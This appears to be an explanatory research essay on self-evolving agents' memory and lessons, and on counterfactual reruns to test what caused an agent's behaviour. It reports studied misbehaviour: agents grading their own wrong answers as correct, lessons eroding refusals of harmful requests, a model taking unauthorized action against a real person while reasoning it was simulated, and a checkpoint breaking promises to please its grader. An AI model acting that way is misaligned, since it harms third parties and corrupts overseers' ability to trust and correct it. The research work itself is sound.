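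If an earlier lesson is the source of the error, builders should not show its diagnosis to the model that writes the next one. Arslan had a separate model use the agents' reports to find where a defect started. When no agent had named the true origin, this model found it in 4.1% of cases from the reports and 60.3% from the original documents. Deleting only the clause that gave each agent's suspected origin raised accuracy from the reports to 45.2%. When the agents had named the true origin, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the deletion did not clearly lower accuracy in such cases. Storing observations and diagnoses separately would let builders withhold the diagnoses when they are often wrong.

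If a leaning depends on the model's role or on the conversation, builders can present the log as an unlabeled record in a new conversation and ask for a diagnosis from an outsider's point of view. This takes little effort, but the model may then assign too much blame instead of being defensive, so builders also need to check its diagnoses against cases with known causes.

If the account stays false even in a new conversation with the facts in view, more feedback is unlikely to help. Builders can have a program copy the record of events from the log, so the model can't misstate it, and have a different model write the diagnosis. They can also train the agent's model on failures with known causes. This remedy is most suitable when the leaning comes from training, as with the models that learned to argue around their rules. Replacing the model without checking the new one may only replace one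 leaning with another, such as GPT-4.1 mini's tendency to blame the first stage.

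## Whether a lesson must be true to change what the agent does

On a practical view, a lesson is useful if the agent performs better with it than without it, even if the lesson wrongly explains the run it came from.

A false cause can lead an agent to apply good advice in the wrong situations. An agent that wrongly blames a deadline for its skipped tests may follow the advice to run them only when a deadline is close. A defender of the practical view can accept this objection, because the effect would show up in further measurements of performance. The dispute is therefore about how wrong lessons affect performance.

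### ReasoningBank's gains

The best evidence for the practical view is that ReasoningBank works. Besides the gain with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ouyang and colleagues report that its lessons raised the success rate on WebArena from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points. The agents also needed fewer steps.

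Adding lessons from failures to lessons from successes improved the agent's performance. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both.

Many of these lessons started from a false premise, because the model correctly judged whether its own runs had succeeded only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. In the other cases, it had to explain the failure of a run that had succeeded or the success of one that had failed. The lessons still helped. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly flipping a share of the true verdicts. Success rates were similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest when every verdict was true.

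Random flips are an easy test, because a real judge may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. And a comparison with no memory can't show which part of a lesson helps, because the lesson adds a diagnosis, advice and extra text all at once.

### Changing the lesson and leaving the rest

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered what agents had in memory to measure how much the agents' behavior depends on stored experience. They call this dependence experience faithfulness. It differs from the faithfulness of an explanation, since an agent can depend heavily on a false lesson.

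They tested four memory designs with 13 models in nine environments, including web browsing, household chores, mathematics and factual questions. Three of the designs give the agent both raw experience (full records of past runs) and condensed experience (short lessons). The fourth, ReasoningBank, gives it only lessons.

The researchers either emptied the raw records but kept the heading that introduces them, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. In other versions, they emptied the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles," replaced them with strings of symbols, or replaced some of their words with error tags.

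Agents depended on the raw records. In household tasks, a team of agents built on Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time, but only 47.8% when its reference records came from unrelated tasks. When symbols replaced its lessons, it still succeeded 77.6% of the time. Larger models succeeded more often but showed the same gap.

ReasoningBank has no raw records that could overshadow its lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, had little effect and sometimes raised success slightly.

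This is also a problem for the practical view, because if symbols do about as well as advice, the advice isn't what makes the lesson useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents may respond to superficial features, such as the presence of a correctly formatted block of text.

These results call for caution because each site had between 106 and 187 tasks, so luck alone could move a success rate by several points, which is about the size of ReasoningBank's whole benefit. The corrupted lesson that the researchers print is also still readable, and its advice to look up an exact name is largely intact. Most importantly, none of the altered lessons they print gives a plausible but wrong cause. The experiment shows that agents can often do without a lesson's content, but it doesn't show how they respond to content that is convincing and false.

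### Why agents might neglect their lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many lessons are too vague to guide an action or don't fit the task. To study this, they collected WebArena tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. The lessons distracted the agent from its goal in some of these tasks. In others, the agent relied on assumptions that didn't match the page, or reached a conclusion without checking it. Distraction accounted for 61% to 87% of these failures with two Qwen models, but less than half with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

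In one case, a user asked what refund to expect for a canceled order, including shipping. With lessons, the agent cited one that advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible, and reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened a canceled order, checked the shipping charge and correctly reported $365.42. The agent did not ignore its lessons here. Small average effects may hide some tasks where lessons help and others where they hurt.

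The second proposed cause is that lessons have little influence inside the models. The researchers used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output. In Qwen3 models, lessons consistently scored low, raw records scored moderately, and the log of the current run dominated the later layers.

A third possibility is that the model may already know enough to answer without its memory. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62% and 48% correctly with its memory intact. Altering the raw records or the lessons gave scores between 63% and 65% on the first set and between 43% and 47% on the second. With 100 questions in each set, differences this small could be due to chance.

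### Lessons from an unlucky run

A lesson can have a clear effect when the agent faces a simple choice, as in Nakayashiki's experiment with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. But after the better tool failed by chance, models given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they were given an irrelevant note.

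A reported failure might make models switch tools whatever is in their memory. To allow for that, Nakayashiki subtracted the rates after a success of the better tool:

effect of the lesson = (11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points

The first bracket is for models with a lesson from the run they had just heard about, and the second is for models with the irrelevant note.

The lesson had this effect only when it followed a report that the better tool had failed. When models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time. The experiment didn't include a note that restated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from mentioning the failure twice.

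The effect was 18.1 points in the half of the tasks where the record did not rule out a continuing fault, and 4.2 points in the half where the record included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events.

Besides using one instruction for both successes and failures, Nakayashiki tried adding a note to ReasoningBank's original instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not by its outcome. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

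| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
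| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The added note helped less than the shared instruction, lowering the average only to 7.5%. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. No failure in the experiment signaled a real fault, so it remains possible that the new instructions would also stop an agent from learning that a tool has broken.

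Some of the lessons that misled models were true. After a backup failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other backup tool in the same run. That is sensible advice right after a failure, but in a new session the model cited it as a reason to *start* with the worse tool, before anything had failed. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. That lesson was accurate, but the model would have chosen the better tool without it.

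Lucky successes, by contrast, had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One explanation, which Nakayashiki didn't test, is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures encourages models to change what they do.

### When a lesson takes hold

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues mostly measured whether agents completed whole tasks, while Nakayashiki measured a single choice. If the better tool is 25 percentage points more reliable, choosing the worse one in an extra 11.2% of runs lowers the overall success rate by only 0.112 × 25, or about 2.8 points. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark with 100 or 200 tasks.

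The situations also differed, since a model answering factual questions can rely on what it already knows and an agent on a website can read the page in front of it. A lesson has the most influence when it recommends a specific action and the rest of the context leaves the choice open. This would explain why the effect Nakayashiki measured was about four times as large when the record didn't rule out a continuing fault.

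Definite advice doesn't always change what a model does. Nakayashiki also gave the models a stored note that only told them to use the worse tool first on every run. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool only four times. Yet their own lessons led them to choose it 12.5% and 10.5% of the time after a chance failure. Perhaps these models disregard a bare command but accept one that comes with a plausible reason. If so, an explanation doesn't have to be true to make a lesson more persuasive. However, these lessons also differed from the command in other ways.

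### Wrong answers that the agent trusts

The agents discussed so far each read one lesson or a few. Agents that run for months read entries they wrote after reading earlier ones, so mistakes could build up.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store each answer with their own grade for it. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. Having another model regrade the answers helped little, because both models tended to misgrade the same ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, the correlation between grade and correctness rose from 0.22 to only 0.32 when GPT-5.4 helped correct the grades, but to 0.81 with a checker that looked up evidence.

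They then ran an agent on 1,534 database questions. For each one, it retrieved the four most similar past questions, with its answers and grades. The researchers modeled how mistakes accumulate:

e = e₀ + κp

share of new trusted answers that are wrong = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Here p is the share of trusted answers in memory that are wrong, e is the agent's error rate, and e₀ is the error rate when p = 0. κ measures how much wrong memories add to the error rate. The agent trusts a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a correct one with probability s. From the agent's logs, the researchers estimated e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, p should settle at 45%, and the observed share was 42%. If past mistakes had no effect on new ones (κ = 0), p should settle at only 28%.

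The 28% baseline is doubtful because it rests on an assumed error rate of 32%, whereas the same agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. Putting 47.6% into the formula gives a memory that is 43% wrong without any feedback, which is about what the researchers observed. Lenient grading of a difficult task could therefore explain most of the result, which makes it weaker evidence that errors compound.

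Still, misplaced trust lowered accuracy. When Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grades of answers that showed signs of error, such as a query that crashed or returned nothing, and changed nothing else about the agent, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two orderings of the questions. Accuracy with no memory was 52.4%, so even memory full of inflated grades helped slightly. The experiment used graded answers rather than written lessons, but it suggests that the practical view could be right about the average lesson and builders could still have a reason to care about truth.

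### Harmless tasks and less cautious agents

The practical view also depends on which kind of performance someone measures. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the one that altered agents' memories, let agents gather experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. With a memory of routines from past web and household tasks, all seven models carried out more of the harmful requests on all three benchmarks.

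The same seven models also became less safe with ReasoningBank. For five of them, the researchers ran a comparison without the lessons, lengthening the standing instructions by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful browsing requests that the agents carried out.

| Model | Before gathering experience | With lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
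| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer prompts don't explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the content of the lessons does, and the gradient method supports this conclusion, since the lessons strongly influenced the output in every layer of Qwen3-32B. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that agents neglect the content of their lessons. However, the prompts differed, and the comparison here didn't replace the lessons with irrelevant remarks or symbols. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, those replacements preserved most of the lessons' benefit, so they might also preserve some of the harm.

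The researchers also read cases where lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the lesson described how to get things done, either as a general procedure or as an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in a few, such as lighting something. In others, the lesson helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it completed a harmful task it would otherwise have botched. These cases, which reflect greater competence rather than greater willingness, made up only 5% of GPT-4o's cases on the browsing benchmark but 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's on household tasks.

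*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

### Reinforced dispositions or copied errors

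Memory leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't strengthen a disposition, and deleting the memory returns the agent to where it started. But memory can fill the context with things that trigger the disposition. It can also pass on particular mistakes, as when Asadolahi and colleagues' agent reused wrong answers, or the Reflexion agent kept writing lessons about the wrong household task.

The agents probably became less safe because the lessons gave them pages of advice on getting things done. The models already had competing tendencies to carry out requests and to refuse harmful ones, and this advice favored the first. In ReasoningBank's case, retrieving more lessons at once made the agent less safe, which fits this explanation. Copied errors can't explain the loss of safety, because the tasks were harmless and a lesson about completing a purchase can be entirely correct, so a builder who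 checked every lesson for accuracy would find nothing to remove.

Reinforcement would require a loop in which a tendency produces behavior, the agent stores lessons from that behavior, and those lessons make the behavior more common. The main safety experiments had no such loop for harmful requests, because the agents stored lessons only from harmless tasks. The share of harmful requests the agents carried out rose early and then mostly leveled off, although Zhao and colleagues report that safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

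The researchers came closer to a feedback loop when they added experience from 50 harmful tasks. GPT-4o became steadily more likely to carry out harmful tasks when its memory contained only runs in which it had done so. Including refusals largely prevented this, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. The researchers chose which runs entered the memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that stored its own mix of refusals and compliance would drift toward either one.

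## How to test whether a lesson names the real cause

Anyone who can rerun an agent can test the cause its lesson names. They can remove that factor and rerun the agent to check whether the factor triggered the behavior. They can then restore it and rerun with different weights, such as those of an earlier checkpoint, to check whether the behavior came from the model's disposition.

These reruns are relevant to all the disputes about lessons because they provide a correct answer to compare with each diagnosis. Researchers can then measure whether the agent or an outsider explained the behavior better, and whether more feedback or special training improved the explanation.

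### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent releases an update without running a required check, and in its lesson it blames a close deadline. The tester restarts the agent from just before it learned of the deadline and runs it 400 times under each of three conditions.

| Weights | Deadline | Runs in which the agent skipped the check |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Close | 248 of 400 (62%) |
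| Current | Removed | 232 of 400 (58%) |
| Earlier checkpoint | Close | 36 of 400 (9%) |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Removing the deadline changes the rate by 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04, with a margin of 1.96 · √(0.2356/400 + 0.2436/400) = 0.068, so the interval runs from −2.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Changing the weights makes a difference of 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53, with a margin of 0.055, so that interval runs from 47.5 to 58.5 points.

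The lesson fails to name the real cause, because the deadline may have had no effect, and even the largest effect in the interval would leave most of the skipping unexplained. The agent habitually skips this check, and it acquired most of that habit after the earlier checkpoint.

Now suppose the agent skips the check in only 12% of runs without the deadline, instead of 58%. The deadline's effect is then 50 percentage points, with an interval from 44.3 to 55.7, and the lesson has correctly named the trigger. Of every 100 runs with the deadline, about 62 skip the check, and at most 12 of those would have skipped it anyway. The deadline therefore caused at least 50 of the 62 skips, or about 81%.

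But the earlier checkpoint skipped the check in only 9% of runs under the same deadline. The lesson leaves out the disposition that gave the deadline such a large effect.

The fourth and last condition is the earlier checkpoint with no deadline. If its rate is 7%, the deadline added 2 points before the training and 50 points after it. The difference of 48 points (interval 41.2 to 54.8) measures how much more sensitive to deadlines the agent became.

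### Running the counterfactual instead of inferring it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should save the agent and its environment partway through a run, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. Having a capable model read the log and infer what would have happened without the deadline would be much easier, but they argue that this isn't enough, because a reader of a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

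A collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contained planted attacks, illustrates the problem. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the attacks that succeeded, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behavior it sought, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference between services and local files. Similarly, if nearly all of an agent's tasks have close deadlines, nearly all of its skipped checks will come with close deadlines too, even if the deadlines don't cause the skipping.

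Restoring a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed script in place of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved file had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched the original run.

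The mismatches never changed the final result of a task. A test of a lesson compares how often a behavior occurs, so the restored runs only have to show it about as often as uninterrupted runs do, not reproduce a run exactly. A tester can check this by including some restored runs with nothing changed.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a larger experiment, which they haven't carried out, and estimate that it would need the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent comparisons to reliably detect differences of 8 to 10 points. Showing that an effect is smaller than 5 points would take about 1,500. The three conditions in the worked example already require 1,200 runs, although each run can stop as soon as the agent runs the check or releases the update.

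The tester also has to decide where to restart. If the deadline made the agent rush its earlier work, deleting the deadline just before the release would leave that rushed work in place, so the test would measure only the deadline's direct effect on the final decision. To measure the whole effect, the tester has to restart before the agent first reads about the deadline.

### Removing one sentence at a time

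A tester who doesn't know which factor to remove can score every sentence in the agent's history. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Why Behind the Action* without running the agent again. They calculate the probability the model assigns to the agent's chosen action when parts of the history are missing.

They begin by revealing the history one step at a time and noting which steps make the action much more probable. Within those steps, they score each sentence s in two ways. Writing a for the action and H for the history up to the end of that step:

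drop = log P(a | H) − log P(a | H without s)

hold = log P(a | s alone) − log P(a | H)

The drop is large if the action depends on the sentence, and the hold is high if the sentence alone is enough to support the action. The sentence's score is the sum of the drop and the hold. In the worked example, if removing the deadline lowered the probability of skipping the check from 0.62 to 0.12, the drop would be 1.64. If it lowered the probability only to 0.58, the drop would be 0.07.

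Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs by agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one run, an agent instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring sentences came from an earlier message in which the user reported earning money with an expensive laptop, so the memory of that one success apparently influenced the agent more than its instructions did.

In another case, an agent failed to find a report the user had asked about, claimed to have found "alternative sources," and wrote a training manual. According to the scores, the manual came mainly from details in the user's request, and the searches contributed little. This method could have exposed a lesson that falsely credited the alternative sources.

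In 94% of cases, the highest-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had picked, compared with 81% when the researchers scored sentences only by removing them. This is stronger evidence that the results are plausible than that they are correct, because the annotators chose the sentences that looked most likely to have driven the action. A better check would be to delete the top sentence, run the agent again, and see whether it acts the same way.

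In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), two methods that remove parts of the history needed about 41 and 64 passes through the model per question, and took roughly 10 to 16 seconds with models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. That is far less computation than hundreds of reruns would take, though a 70-billion-parameter model would be slower.

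Liu and colleagues' method needs only three passes through a small substitute model and takes 2 to 3 seconds. It also lets an auditor ask about one aspect of an action, such as which policy justified a cancellation or where the booking number came from. However, it identifies the relevant parts of the visible history, and they distinguish this from finding causes inside the model that acted.

Sentence scores require access to the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. They also measure only the influence of text in the context, so confirming that a disposition is the cause still requires testing a model with different weights.

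### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized action against a real person unconnected to the exercise. In its reasoning, the model treated this person as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the behavior.

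On long tasks, agents often replace older parts of their history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the action and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and outside the exercise. They let the model continue, simulating tool responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the person and the limits of its task.

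With about four additions, the model usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to proceed reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

This counts against the reason the model gave, though it doesn't rule it out. The additions changed the evidence about the person, but they may not have changed what the model assumed while it was working. It sometimes still called the person simulated, so that assumption could have persisted despite the evidence and contributed. The rate was also already at its maximum, so an addition could have slightly weakened a very strong tendency without lowering the rate.

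Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning. It used clearly invalid arguments more often than the other models tested, and these arguments all supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. For instance, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. It also became more likely to call the person simulated as the task went on, so lessons written at the end of a run may be less reliable.

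The researchers repeated the replay with other models, which changes the weights. Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5 but not Claude Opus 5.5, often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

In a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 carried out the same general kind of action in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Yet Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 had both often gone ahead in the replay. One likely reason for the difference is that the replay started from Mythos 5's own summary when it was about to act, so the other models were continuing its plan.

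The starting point probably affected Mythos 5 as well. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took any unsanctioned action in only 9 of the original 43 runs. To compare models' dispositions, a tester should restart the run from a point before the first model has formed its plan.

### Comparing checkpoints of one model

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the full four-condition test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether reinforcement learning had made OpenAI's o3 more inclined to seek high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that rates a model's answers. They used checkpoints from a training run designed to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

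In one test, researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
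|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. The formula in the worked example gives a 62-point increase in the effect of the belief between the two checkpoints, with an interval from about 53 to 71. If the late checkpoint explained a broken promise by saying it had to finish the task, it would be leaving out its tendency to follow the grader, a tendency that had grown during training.

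The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognize it as a test. They made the grader's preferences conflict with another party's because a model told only what the grader likes could infer that its users like the same thing, and might then follow the grader's preference to serve the users.

At the early checkpoint, both altered copies broke the promise much less often than the original, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing only one copy with the original would have mixed this side effect with the effect of the belief, so the experiment needed two. Deleting a deadline to test a lesson causes a similar problem, because it also shortens the prompt and removes a mention of time. Replacing the close deadline with a distant one changes less.

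The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence rose during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In tests aimed at this tendency, two checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of runs but reasoned about the grader in only 30% to 32%. Reading the models' reasoning alone would therefore have missed some of these cases.

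### Where reruns can mislead

Removing only the deadline can mislead a tester if a second pressure is enough on its own to make the agent skip the check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent skips the check in 58% of runs without the deadline, 57% without a user's request to "be quick," and 12% without either. A tester who removed only the deadline would reject a lesson that blamed the deadline, even though the lesson was partly right.

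Testing every combination of five suspected factors takes 2⁵ = 32 conditions, or 12,800 runs at 400 per condition. Running the agent with all five factors, with none, and with each one alone takes only seven conditions, or 2,800 runs. This smaller test can find factors that are sufficient by themselves, but it can miss those that matter only in combination.

A tester who can't separate the causes of a failure should record that. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery. When the agent fails, its developers replay the failure where feasible, varying the model, its written policies and its tools independently. They retrain the model only on failures they attribute to it, and send other faults for repair. If they can't isolate a cause, they label the failure "multi-cause or unknown."

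Changing the weights is a less precise test than changing a sentence, because two checkpoints differ in many ways at once. An earlier checkpoint might skip fewer checks only because it often gets stuck before the release, so the tester should also record how many runs reach that point. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, a late checkpoint might have been better at applying what it had read in the documents, but the changes were smaller in comparisons without the grader, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

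A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one checkpoint identically except for a single reward, such as a bonus for speed. Usually only the developer has the earlier checkpoints and can do this. Other builders can swap in a different released model, but then the difference in behavior may have little to do with the disposition they suspect. For example, the later Claude models in the institute's scenarios behaved better than Mythos 5 but also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement was real.

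Finally, the rerun may differ from the original in ways the tester didn't intend. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four outputs they could compare matched the original. Comparing rates accounts for ordinary randomness, but not for changes to the model or to a website's pages. The tester can simulate the missing parts, but the model may detect the simulation. GPT-6 Astra concluded that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of the institute's scenarios, and the researchers left the model out of their replay analysis for a similar reason. Builders who expect to test a lesson later should save the agent's full state and the tools' responses during the original run.
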